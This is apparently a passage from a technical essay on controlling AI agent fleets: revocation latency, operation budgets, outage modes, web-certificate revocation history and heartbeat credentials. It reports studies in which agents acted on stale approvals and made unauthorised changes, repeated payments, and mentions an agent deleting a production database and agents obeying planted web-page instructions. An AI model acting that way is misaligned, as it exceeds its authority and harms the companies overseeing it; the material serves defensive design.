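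A common middle course is read-only operation, in which the agent can look things up and prepare work but cannot change anything. The designer has to define "read" carefully, because an agent that has read salaries can do harm by sending them to someone, and even a request for a web page passes information to whoever runs the site. A read-only mode should therefore also block outgoing messages and most network access. Web searches can continue if they use stored pages. OpenAI (2026), for example, requires Codex on the company's own machines to use cached search results instead of live ones.

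A company can build a rough version of this mode from Codex's layers. It would install a device requirement that limits the agent to read-only work, and a cloud requirement that also allows changes within the project folder. The cloud requirement takes precedence, so developers can normally edit files there. If Codex starts without the cloud requirements, which OpenAI's documentation says can happen, the device requirement still applies and the agent can only read. OpenAI itself combines cloud requirements, Mac device settings and local files. It says this lets it keep a consistent baseline while testing different configurations for different teams.

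The same arrangement works in Claude Code only until it first fetches the cloud rules successfully. After that, the cached cloud rules replace most of the device rules every time Claude Code starts, including during an outage.

The enforcer can also hold the agent's proposed changes until contact returns, then check each one against the new rules before releasing it. This works for invoices and routine emails, but not for time-sensitive actions such as buying at today's price. The agent must be told that a change is pending so that it does not repeat the request. Asking a person to approve each risky call also works for a developer with one agent, but not for a fleet of 2,000 running overnight.

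The example company could tighten its restrictions as an outage continues:

| Time since the last confirmed contact | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | Everything its cached rules allow |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | Read, and make internal changes that are easy to undo |
| More than 1 hour | Read only, with no outgoing messages |
| No valid rules at all | No tool calls |

The right times depend on how much damage an agent could do in each interval. The enforcer should measure elapsed time from the latest signed timestamp it has received, not from its last attempt to connect, and should keep the count through a restart. If restarting reset the count, an agent that crashed and restarted every nine minutes would never leave the first row.

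Even the strictest mode must let the enforcer renew its identity, fetch a bundle and send its logs so that it can recover. Claude Code keeps its sign-in commands available for the same reason. The company should disconnect a few agents on purpose to test the rules that apply only during an outage. Otherwise, a mistake in those rules will first appear during a real outage.

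## Calculating what a stale policy can permit

A company that is choosing a polling interval or a cache limit needs to know how many wrong actions each choice could allow. The basic estimate is a multiplication:

calls under old rules = number of agents × calls per second × average delay in seconds

forbidden calls = calls under old rules × share of those calls that the new rule forbids

The delay runs from the authority's decision until an enforcer applies the new rule.

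Suppose each of the example company's 2,000 enforcers polls once an hour, at times spread evenly through the hour, and the authority publishes a ban. The enforcers receive it after 1,800 seconds on average and 3,600 at most. At two calls a second, an agent makes 3,600 calls under the old rules on average and 7,200 at most, and the whole fleet makes about 7.2 million. If the ban covers 0.1% of those calls, the enforcers allow about 7,200 forbidden calls.

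If agents poll every 60 seconds, the average wait for new rules falls to 30 seconds. In that time, each agent makes 60 calls under the old rules and the fleet makes 120,000, of which the new rules forbid 120.

The share needs more care than the other numbers. A share of 0.1% could mean that one in every thousand calls each agent attempts is forbidden, or that two agents attempt only forbidden calls and the rest attempt none. With hourly polls, the expected total is 7,200 in both cases. The real total will be close to that in the first case, but in the second it could be anywhere from almost zero to 14,400, depending on when the two agents poll. An attacker who has hijacked an agent can also make all of its calls forbidden ones, so an auditor should repeat the calculation for a single agent with a share of 100%.

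The delay also includes the time staff need to write, test and sign the ban. If that takes ten minutes, the fleet makes another 2.4 million calls in the meantime, including 2,400 forbidden ones. This increases the number of forbidden calls by a third under hourly polling. Under 60-second polling, preparation time accounts for 2,400 of the 2,520 forbidden calls, so a company that already polls every minute would prevent far more of them by preparing its emergency rules in advance than by polling faster.

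### Why a polling interval is not a limit

These figures assume that every poll succeeds. If one enforcer loses its connection for a day, its agent makes 172,800 calls under the old rules, which is more than the connected fleet makes while waiting for a 60-second poll. Polling every second would not help, because every poll would fail while the enforcer was disconnected.

The number of calls a stale policy can permit is limited only if cached rules expire and the enforcer then blocks calls. If the rules expire L seconds after the last signed confirmation that they were current, an agent making r calls a second can make at most r × L calls under the old rules after a change. With a ten-minute expiry and two calls a second, that is 1,200 calls per agent, or 2.4 million across a fleet of 2,000 agents if every enforcer lost contact just after its last confirmation. There is no such limit if an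 enforcer fails open when the rules expire or, like Claude Code by default, applies cached rules of any age.

Clock error raises the limit slightly. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the limit for single-use permissions that one service issues and another accepts. If a permission lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the agent can use it no later than τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a ten-minute lifetime and clocks accurate to within five seconds, the limit is 610 seconds.

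The company does not fully control the call rate r, which is a weakness of the r × L calculation. A faster model, a programming loop or an attacker could raise an agent's rate from two calls a second to 100, and the agent could then make 60,000 calls before the ten-minute expiry.

### Counting actions instead of seconds

An operation budget removes the agent's speed from the calculation. The authority gives an agent permission for a fixed number of actions, say 50, and the agent must renew it before taking a 51st. South proposed such credentials in 2025, arguing that time-based expiry works poorly for fast agents. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), Parakhin gives a proof and compares budgets with three other methods.

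Parakhin starts by comparing credentials to the data cached in a computer processor. Each core keeps local copies of data because fetching from main memory is slow. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other cores become stale, and a cache-coherence protocol stops those cores from relying on them. A credential is likewise a copy of a permission, made when the authority issued the credential, and a revocation is a change that has to reach every copy.

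In MESI, a common protocol for keeping processor caches consistent, a core's copy of data is modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. Parakhin matches these states, in that order, to a permission that an agent may delegate, one that a single agent holds, one that several agents share, and one that the authority has revoked. The match is imperfect because permissions can expire or run out, and MESI has no equivalent. But chip designers have long dealt with stale copies, and their solutions correspond to four ways of revoking an agent's authority.

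In the table, v is the agent's speed in operations per tick, where a tick is one step of simulated time. The last column gives the results for one agent that performs 100 operations per tick and loses its permission at the start.

| Method | How the agent loses its permission | Most operations after revocation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The permission expires after a fixed time | v × TTL | 6,000 (TTL of 60 ticks) |
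| Check-on-use | The agent checks with the authority at intervals as it works | v × (network delay + check interval) | 2,400 (check every 23 ticks) |
| Immediate invalidation | The authority sends a message at once | v × network delay | 500 (delay of 5 ticks) |
| Operation budget | The agent runs out and cannot renew | n | 50 (n = 50) |

Suppose the authority grants a budget of n operations and revokes the permission after the agent has used k of them. The agent can perform at most n − k more before it must contact the authority, which refuses to renew. The number of operations after revocation therefore cannot exceed n. This limit holds however fast the agent works, because a faster agent only reaches the refusal sooner.

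The proof concerns a permission that the authority has withdrawn completely. It applies to a change of rules only if the authority refuses to renew any budget until the enforcer has loaded the latest bundle. Otherwise a renewal would give the agent another 50 calls under the old rules.

### How much the simulation shows

Most of the 120-fold advantage that budgets show over leases in the simulation comes from the settings. At 100 operations per tick, a lease of half a tick would have permitted 50 operations, the same as a budget of 50. In another scenario, a budget of 100 permitted 16 operations on average and a lease permitted about 2,951. That lease was set to 3,000 ticks and the run lasted only 300, so the lease could not have expired during the run.

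Slow agents got no benefit from the budget. In a banking scenario where ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick, a budget of 60 permitted 32.3 unauthorised operations on average, slightly more than the 29.9 under a 120-tick lease. Immediate invalidation permitted the fewest, at 14.9.

Parakhin also reports that the formulas predicted the results in the table exactly. For check-on-use, however, the prediction of 2,400 assumes a network delay of one tick, and the scenario sets it at five. With a delay of five ticks, the formula gives 2,800, so the result is within the limit but does not match it. All ten runs of this scenario gave identical results because nothing in it varied. They confirm that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but they are not evidence about real agents or networks. No scenario had more than ten agents.

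The proof of the budget's advantage does not depend on the simulation, though. If an agent makes two calls a second, a budget of 50 calls permits as much as a 25-second lease. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 100 calls a second, the lease permits 2,500 calls and the budget still permits 50. Budgets are therefore most useful where an agent's speed is unpredictable or an attacker might control it.

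The limit applies to each capability, or separate permission. An agent with a budget of 50 calls for each of ten tools can make up to 500 calls after a revocation. Across the example fleet, a single budget of 50 per agent permits up to 100,000 calls under old rules. If the agents' renewals are spread evenly, about half of each budget will remain when a rule changes, so the expected number is 50,000 calls. If 0.1% of those calls are forbidden, the fleet would be expected to make 50 forbidden calls.

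A budget for each agent does not cap what a group of agents can do together. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that share a task. For purchases, it proposes reserving part of the total before each purchase so that no other agent can use that part, much like the central reserve in the $10,000 example.

### Idle agents and single harmful actions

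An agent that pauses keeps the rest of its budget. If it makes ten calls and then waits a month for a reply from a supplier, it can make its remaining 40 calls under month-old rules. This stays within Parakhin's limit, but few companies would be happy with it.

The remedy is to add a time limit, as prepaid phone and data services have long done. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz et al., 2019) specifies how a network grants a customer a quota of units. The equipment providing the service must request a new quota when the customer has used all the units or when the quota's validity time ends, even if units remain. Vault, a current security product, offers the same combination for access tokens. In an example from HashiCorp's *Tokens*, a token expires after two requests or one hour, whichever comes first.

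An agent making r calls a second, with a budget of n calls and a time limit of L seconds, can make at most n or r × L calls under old rules, whichever is smaller. With a budget of 50 calls and a limit of one minute, a runaway agent making 100 calls a second can make at most 50, and an agent making one call every ten seconds can make at most six.

A more basic objection is that an agent may need only one call to do serious harm. Parakhin illustrates the danger of slow revocation with an AI coding agent that deleted a production database, but a deletion can take a single command, which a budget of 50 would still allow. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose its remaining operations to do the most damage, and leaves this as an open problem. A budget also cannot undo a disclosure, since an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents after the authority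 revokes its access.

A company can reduce this risk by deducting more from an agent's budget for dangerous actions. With a budget of 50 units, a database lookup might use one unit and a payment 50, so an agent could make at most one payment before renewing. If a deletion required 51 units, it would exceed any agent's budget, so every deletion would need a decision from the centre.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a related system for extra permissions that an agent requests during a task. Each permission drains a budget at its own rate for as long as the agent holds it, and the budget refills slowly up to a maximum. If the budget reaches zero, the system revokes all the extra permissions. Helpers draw on their parent's budget. Repeated requests, including refused ones, increase the amount of budget that permissions use. Each request's contribution to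 this increase halves after a set time, so the amount rises quickly when an agent stuck in a loop sends a burst of requests and falls again once the burst ends.

The number of budget units an action uses depends on somebody's judgement of how dangerous it is, and that judgement can be wrong. If a company assigns one unit to every email because most are harmless, an agent can email the salary file to a stranger and use only one unit. For actions the company cannot reverse, a check at the tool or the centre is safer than any budget above one unit.

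### Keeping an accurate count

An agent can exceed its budget of 50 calls if a retried renewal accidentally grants it another 50. Suppose an enforcer requests a renewal, the reply is slow, and the enforcer tries again. If the authority treats the retry as a new request and both replies arrive, the agent has 100 calls. To prevent this, the enforcer should number each renewal and use the same number when it retries, so that the authority can resend the budget it has already granted.

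*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error in approvals for high-risk actions. In its example, a user approves one $500 transfer, and the system issues a token that works only once. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. The system issues a new single-use token, and the user pays $1,000 in total.

In 10,152 runs, the researchers left agents from three model families unsure whether an action had succeeded. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of runs, and in 58% of those where a confirmation had gone missing. A system that tracked only used tokens issued a fresh one every time, while a system with a permanent record of each approval and its remaining uses issued none. The system with the permanent record also kept to its limits in 7,896 tests with budgets of one to ten uses, and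 in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the program. However, the tool must also recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of acting twice.

The record is cheap to keep. Each use took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and the system could handle 4,650 operations a second.

### What a budget costs

The example fleet makes 4,000 calls a second, so a budget of 50 calls requires 80 renewals a second, well within the capacity that Xu and colleagues measured. If a renewal takes 50 milliseconds, each agent spends 0.2% of its time waiting, compared with 10% if it waited for a central decision on every call.

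A bigger problem is that agents stop working when the authority goes down. An agent with a full budget uses it up in 25 seconds, and the average agent has half a budget left, so half the fleet stops within 12.5 seconds and all of it within 25. Even restarting the central service for routine maintenance could stop every agent. The company would need several copies of the service, and every copy must receive a revocation before it grants another renewal. Otherwise, the agent could renew with a copy that has not yet received the revocation.

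A larger budget makes outages easier to survive but permits more calls under old rules:

| Budget per agent | Renewals per second | Longest an agent can work without the centre | Most calls under old rules, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 5 seconds | 20,000 |
| 50 | 80 | 25 seconds | 100,000 |
| 1,200 | 3.3 | 10 minutes | 2.4 million |

The last two columns rise together because they describe the same calls. If an agent can make 1,200 calls while the authority is down, it can also make 1,200 calls after a revocation that has not reached it. No choice of budget or lease avoids this, but a company can set these separately for each tool, for example by allowing 1,200 lookups and only one payroll write between renewals. Payroll writes are rare, so the stricter limit adds few renewals, and agents can keep doing lookups during an outage.

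Renewing a budget early saves an agent from waiting when its budget runs out, and Bertz et al. recommend it for prepaid services. But the new budget must replace the old one. If an enforcer renews with 10 calls left and adds 50, its agent can make 60 calls instead of 50. The prepaid system avoids this error because equipment that reports its usage has no units left until the new quota arrives.

### When the agent's own copy of the rules is stale

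Once an enforcer has the new rules, it can block forbidden calls, but the agent may still be planning around the old rules. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. The study measured whether the agent did anything the current policy forbade, and whether it completed the actions that the task required and the current policy allowed. Each method had 240 trials, 120 of which included such an action.

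| Method | Actions that broke current policy | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the cached policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the current policy before proposing an action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread, then check the action's policy version | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The cached policy gave the wrong result every time, allowing newly forbidden actions and blocking newly permitted ones. The experiment covered only actions that the policy change affected, so it does not show that half of all actions under stale rules cause violations. In the example fleet, the ban affects one call in a thousand. The experiment is more useful for comparing the cached policy with rereading, which removed all but one of the violations and lost none of the required work.

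Adding a version check stopped the last violation but also blocked 37 legitimate actions. The check required each action to have valid links to the current policy and to the records behind it, and only 170 of the 240 proposals did. A company might accept 37 needless refusals to prevent one bad payroll payment, but probably not to prevent one bad routine message.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran the version check on proposals that agents had prepared under the old policy. It blocked every wrong action, but the agents completed none of the 120 required actions. The researchers then sent each agent a message that identified the mismatch and gave it one chance to correct its proposal, but none of the corrections passed. Agents that reread the policy and started again completed all 120 actions.

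Blocking a wrong action doesn't produce the right one, because the enforcer can only accept or reject what an agent proposes. Suppose the payroll ban comes with a new procedure that requires agents to send changes of bank details to a payroll officer for approval. An agent that read the old rules proposes to update the database. The enforcer correctly blocks the update, but the officer receives nothing, and the employee's next salary goes to a closed account. The agent has to learn of the new procedure and prepare a different action, with a different tool and recipient. Lifting a ban can cause a failure that is harder to notice. An agent with the old rules may never propose the newly permitted action, so the enforcer has nothing to approve and its logs contain no refusal.

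These experiments used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3. Santos-Grueiro ran a similar study with newer models. Partway through a task, the owner of a service withdrew an approval or changed some other condition. The instructions told the agents to act only while their approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change. The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider refused some of the runs.

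| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |

A plain factual notice nearly eliminated the violations, so these models seem to have lacked information rather than the willingness to obey. Giving them a tool to look up the current status worked less reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. Two smaller models benefited less from notices, partly because one of them often sent the final change before a notice could arrive. A company should therefore notify its agents of changes instead of expecting them to check, and keep the enforcer in place for agents that miss or ignore the notice.

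The newer models also recovered better after a refusal if they had a named fallback. In a set of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro silently revoked the agents' approval to publish to a live system, and the service blocked the attempt. In 11 of 12 runs, the three models in the table then published to a test system, which they had separate approval to use and which their instructions named as the fallback. Without a named fallback, an agent may have to renew an approval or repeat an earlier step, and results were more mixed. Of 42 service tasks in which recovery was possible, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30 with proper authority and Sonnet 5.5 completed 16.

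An agent with long-term memory may keep using an old rule after being told that it has changed. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five systems that give agents such a memory, and none reliably stopped returning facts marked as revoked. Some never recorded the revocation, while others recorded it but returned the old fact anyway. Two ranked the revoked record above the current one, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. When the company replaces version 41 of its rules, the enforcer should therefore discard any action that an agent prepared under version 41. It should also include the current rule with each refusal, so that the agent does not have to plan its next step from memory.

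## What web certificates teach about revoking authority

An agent that has lost its permission may still hold a working credential. Websites have the same problem with certificates, which browsers can keep accepting after the issuer revokes them. Browser makers and certificate issuers have tried various remedies for more than 25 years, and researchers have measured how well several of them worked.

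### What a certificate attests

A web certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. When someone opens their bank's website, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Browsers come with a list of root CAs, and a browser accepts the bank's certificate if it can follow a chain of signatures back to one of them.

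The statement can stop being true before the certificate expires. A thief may copy the bank's private key, or the CA may discover that it issued the certificate to an impostor. In 2025, a certificate could last up to 398 days, and a thief who could redirect the bank's visitors could impersonate the bank until it expired. The CA therefore needs a way to revoke the certificate, and browsers need a way to find out.

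### Published lists and online queries

Under the oldest method, each CA publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file containing the serial number of every unexpired certificate the CA has revoked. The list has its own expiry date, so the CA must issue a new list regularly even if nothing has changed. A browser checks a certificate by downloading the list and looking for the certificate's serial number.

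These lists grew too large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome et al., 2015) found that the median certificate had a list of 51 kilobytes, but some lists reached 76 megabytes. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, about 3,000 lists were active in 2025 and totaled 300 megabytes. A browser would have to download all of them repeatedly to be ready for any website.

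The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard from 1999, replaced the download with a query about one certificate. The browser sends the serial number to the CA's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This saves data but delays the start of a secure connection. In Firefox, the median delay was 100 milliseconds. The query also reveals to the CA which website a visitor is opening, and because browsers usually sent these queries unencrypted, anyone on the network path could read them.

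The answers could also be out of date. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, checked several popular CAs and found that all of them prepared answers in advance, each valid for about seven days. A thief could save a "good" answer from just before the revocation and use it until it expired.

### Why browsers accept a missing answer

A browser that gets no answer when it checks whether a certificate has been revoked can fail closed and refuse the connection, or fail open and accept the certificate. Browser makers call these choices hard-fail and soft-fail. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when revocation information was unavailable, and no mobile browser checked for revocation.

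Browser makers had practical reasons for this. The CAs' servers were unreliable, and a browser that refused to open a working website would look broken if a rival opened it. A hotel's Wi-Fi sign-in page appears before the guest has internet access, so the browser can't reach the CA to check the page's certificate. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* adds that frequent false alarms teach people to click through security warnings.

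But soft-fail makes the check useless against the attacker it is meant to stop. To use a stolen key, a thief has to place a computer between the victim and the real website, for example by controlling a café's Wi-Fi. From there the thief can also block the query to the CA, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. The check works only when nobody is interfering with the network, and then the visitor would usually have reached the real website anyway. Google removed these routine checks from Chrome in 2012.

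An enforcer that treated silence from a revocation service as approval would have the same weakness.

### Stapled answers

OCSP stapling moves the query from the visitor to the website. The web server obtains a signed answer from the CA in advance and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. Visitors no longer wait for the CA or tell it which websites they open. The answer's signature and expiry date prevent the website from forging an answer or reusing an old one indefinitely.

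A thief with a stolen key can leave out the stapled answer, though, and a soft-failing browser will still connect. "Must-staple", a standard from 2015, prevents this with a mark inside the certificate that requires the browser to refuse the connection unless a fresh answer comes with it. The thief cannot remove the mark without invalidating the CA's signature.

Must-staple was a sound design, but it needed support from CAs, web servers and browsers. In 2018, Chung, Lok and colleagues tested all three in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* They found that only 0.02% of certificates carried the must-staple mark and that Firefox was the only major browser to enforce it. APNIC's *Incorporating OCSP Must-Staple into certificates* (2019) reports that the team sent 14,634 queries an hour to 536 of the CAs' OCSP servers. Over four months, 36.8% of the servers had at least one outage, typically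 lasting a few hours (Chung, 2019). Apache and Nginx, the two popular web server programs in the study, did not fetch OCSP answers in advance.

A server that fetched each answer a day before the old one expired could have survived an outage of a few hours. The common server programs did not do this, so a fault at the CA could take a must-staple website offline. Scott Helme, a security researcher, says website operators did not want their sites to depend on a server they didn't control. Google's reasons were similar. In a discussion titled *Feature request*, a Chrome developer wrote that the company's measurements showed must-staple was "not quite ready for prime time", though it was not fundamentally flawed.

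### Lists that the browser maker pushes

The browser maker can instead collect revocations from all the CAs and send them to its browsers in advance. An attacker then gains nothing by blocking one query, because the browser already has the list. To hide a revocation, the attacker would have to have been blocking the browser's updates since before the certificate was revoked.

Google began doing this with CRLSets, short lists of revocations that it selects and sends to Chrome. Liu and colleagues compared these lists with the total number of revocations. They used 74 scans of the whole internet from between October 2013 and March 2015, which contained about 5.1 million valid website certificates. CAs had revoked more than 8% of these, probably in part because of Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that exposed many private keys. CRLSets covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

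Mozilla's CRLite includes every revoked certificate that appears in the public certificate logs. It stores them in filters, which are compact structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. A simple filter never misses a revoked certificate but wrongly flags some good ones. Since Mozilla can get a nearly complete list of certificates from the logs, it can work out in advance which good ones the first filter will flag, and build a second filter to separate them from the revoked ones. Early versions still used too much data. The current design, Clubcard, made CRLite small enough for all desktop users, starting with Firefox 137 in 2025.

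| | Chrome's CRLSets | Firefox's CRLite |
|---|---|---|
| Revocations included | About 35,000 of 4 million | All those in the public logs |
| Size | 600 kilobytes | 300 kilobytes a day on average |
| Update interval | Daily | Every 12 hours |

Firefox downloads a 4-megabyte CRLite snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to open a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla then turned off OCSP for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142.

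Mozilla argues that a revocation list must be complete because nobody can reliably tell which revocations matter. About half of revocations come with no stated reason, and certificate owners may prefer not to admit that their key was stolen.

Helme doubts that CRLite suits devices less powerful than a desktop computer or a good phone. *Atlas* (2026), a system for connected devices from different manufacturers, instead sends compressed lists to the devices' gateways, so a small sensor does not have to store one. A company could likewise keep the list at its tool gateway instead of storing a copy with every agent.

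### Certificates that expire within days

If a certificate lasts only six days, a thief can use a stolen key for at most six days, even if the CA never revokes the certificate. That is slightly better than OCSP with responses valid for a week, and the browser only has to check the expiry date. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* (2025) explains that such certificates need no revocation information.

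Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation and the largest CA by certificates issued, has led the move to shorter lifetimes. At the end of 2025, it made six-day certificates available to anyone who asks for them. Its default certificates last 90 days, but on 13 May 2026 it introduced an optional 45-day certificate. heise online's *Web PKI* reports that the default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028.

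Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not intentionally keep records of which visitors opened which websites, but it could have done so by accident, or a government could have forced it to. Aas also wanted a simpler system to run. At its peak, the service received about 340 billion queries a month.

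Operators who had made stapling work lost a good system. In *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, one of them objected that his setup had never failed and that he now had to spend time dismantling it. He said that pushed revocation lists would burden companies that run hundreds of browsers, and that email programs and other software could not be expected to manage them. He also thought very short-lived certificates would not work for him, because changes to his domain records could take two weeks to spread.

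His complaint about data is weak, because CRLite needs 300 kilobytes a day. His point about other software is much stronger, since Mozilla's lists protect Firefox but not a company's mail server. The privacy argument also does not apply to stapling, in which the website, rather than the visitor, contacts the CA. But Let's Encrypt would have had to keep the whole service running for the few customers who used must-staple, which most browsers ignored. Other users told him that six-day certificates were optional, and that the real weakness was his attempting renewal once a week, when the usual software tries twice a day.

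### When thousands of certificates need replacing at once

In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert found a mistake in one of its methods for checking that customers controlled their domains. In this method, the customer publishes a random code in a domain record, and DigiCert had sometimes left out the underscore required before the code. Industry rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. By its own count, it had issued 83,267 of them to 6,807 customers.

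A certificate authority can revoke a certificate in moments, but the customer has to find every machine that uses it, install a replacement and sometimes restart a service. Some customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, could not replace their certificates within a day without interrupting their services. One, the payments company Alegeus, obtained a court order that temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August, about five days after its first notice.

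Let's Encrypt publishes a suggested renewal time for each certificate, which a customer's software can look up. Before a mass revocation, the CA can make those times earlier so that servers automatically fetch replacements first. Browsers also have to cope with a sudden jump in revocations. Ristić questions whether revocation lists pushed to browsers can handle one, and Mozilla is working on better compression for such events.

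### Applying these methods to a fleet

Pushing a complete list of revocations should work even better for agents than for browsers, because a fleet is much smaller than the web. If the example company gives each of its 2,000 agents a numbered place in the list, one bit per agent can show which agents have lost authority, and the whole list takes up 250 bytes. Sending it to 2,000 enforcers every ten seconds would use about 50 kilobytes a second across the fleet, before signatures and network overhead, so the company doesn't need Mozilla's filters.

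Firefox's 12-hour interval would be far too long, since an agent making two calls a second makes 86,400 calls in that time. The list also needs a signed time and an early expiry to guard against freeze attacks. Short-lived identities keep the list small even when agents come and go quickly, because the list no longer needs an entry for an identity that has expired and that the company refuses to renew.

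The web's experience is also a good argument for preferring expiry to queries, but browser makers had to depend on hundreds of servers run by other organisations, while a company can run its own. Ristić suggests that OCSP could still work well in a private system where one party controls both sides. The payroll database could query the company's own revocation service before each write and refuse the write if no answer came. Payroll writes are rare, so the queries would add little overhead, and a revocation would take effect at the next write.

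Expiry still depends on a working centre. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for nearly two and a half hours after finding a problem with one of its own new certificates, according to *Let's Encrypt's Generation Y Intermediates Go Live Today* (2026). That outage would not affect a website that renews a six-day certificate halfway through its life, but an agent with a ten-minute identity would have had to stop. To keep working through the outage, an agent that renewed halfway through would need an identity lasting nearly five hours, and a thief who stole that identity could make about 35,000 calls at the agent's normal speed. A company that wants ten-minute identities should therefore run at least two independent issuing services.

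A fleet with short-lived identities gets some practice at mass replacement automatically, since every agent replaces its identity many times a day. The risk is in the credentials that seldom change, such as the key that signs policy bundles and the identity service's own key. The company should replace these on a schedule, adding each new key everywhere before it removes the old one. It should also decide beforehand which agents may keep an old credential longer in an emergency and who may grant the delay, so that it doesn't have to argue about this with the deadline running, as DigiCert's customers did.

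### Where agents differ from websites

A certificate usually needs revoking because the key is no longer safe or the CA made a mistake. An agent's authority may need revoking even when its key is safe, for example because the agent is following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists many other reasons, including the end of the agent's task, a change of model or prompt, false entries in its memory and an unusual pattern of calls. Revocation is therefore a routine part of running agents, whereas a website's certificate may never need to be revoked.

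In the same paper, each agent is registered, active, suspended or retired. A company can suspend an agent during an investigation, and a retired agent's record is kept for auditors. In a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South warns against revoking an agent's current credentials but leaving its registration and trust relationships in place. South calls this a dormant threat and recommends removing the identity from every connected system. A company can follow both papers by deleting the agent's permissions everywhere and keeping its history in the registry.

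Agents also pass authority to other agents. Suppose a finance agent has a token that lets it read all invoices. It gives a helper a copy limited to one supplier, and the helper gives an outside agent a copy limited to one invoice. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let a holder make these narrower copies without contacting the issuer. If the company then revokes the finance agent's token, the outside agent's copy still passes an offline check.

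South describes revocation down such a chain as largely unsolved. The company can require agents to request every narrower token from a central server, which makes revocation simpler but adds a delay to each request. It can also send revocation messages to the services that accept the tokens, but the messages work only if they arrive. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, would prevent a delegated credential from outliving its parent. The outside agent's access would then end no later than the expiry date of the finance agent's original token, but it could continue after the company revokes that token.

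An agent can also have two sources of authority. If the finance and audit departments have both authorised an agent to read invoices, it should keep working when finance withdraws its permission. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires a revocation to name the particular delegation that has ended, instead of the agent or its whole credential. This makes the effect of simultaneous revocations harder to calculate, because the agent must stop only when both departments have withdrawn permission. A system that worked out the effect of each revocation separately and added up the results would leave the agent running after both had withdrawn.

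Restoring a backup can undo a revocation as well. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) show that when agents copy and modify themselves, an old version may come back with the authority it once had. They require every restored version to get a new identity and a new decision about its permissions. In their design, the program guarding each tool checks every protected action against a current record of the agent's ancestors, and refuses the action if it cannot reach that record. They prove that a revocation then reaches every descendant, but the proof assumes that each protected action passes through such a check.

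### Credentials that need a regular heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the idea of short-lived certificates to agents that start other agents. A helper agent's credential works only together with a recent signed message, or heartbeat, from the parent agent that started it. When the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the helper's credential becomes useless within seconds, without a revocation message having to reach anyone.

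With the recommended settings, it works like this:

1. The parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds. It contains the number of the current ten-second period and takes up 168 bytes.
2. The helper wants to use a tool, and the tool sends it a random number.
3. The helper signs the random number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both, along with its credential.
4. The tool checks both signatures, confirms that the credential belongs to that parent, and compares the heartbeat's period with its own clock. It refuses a heartbeat more than three periods old.

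The tool needs only the parent's public key, which it stored earlier, and a reasonably accurate clock. It does not contact a central server. If W is the greatest age allowed for a heartbeat, h is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the largest clock error, then

longest use after revocation ≤ W + h + ε

With W at 30 seconds, h at 10 seconds and an accurate clock, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake reports a 90-fold reduction from the lifetime of a one-hour access token (3,600 ÷ 40 = 90). The reduction is only 7.5-fold from that of a five-minute certificate, which the paper also lists.

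| Credential | Longest use after revocation | Calls by one agent at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |
| Five-minute certificate | 300 seconds | 600 |
| Heartbeat credential | 40 seconds | 80 |

A 40-second token would have the same limit, but a central service would have to renew it separately for every agent. A parent signs one heartbeat for all its helpers. This advantage matters more than the 90-fold figure.

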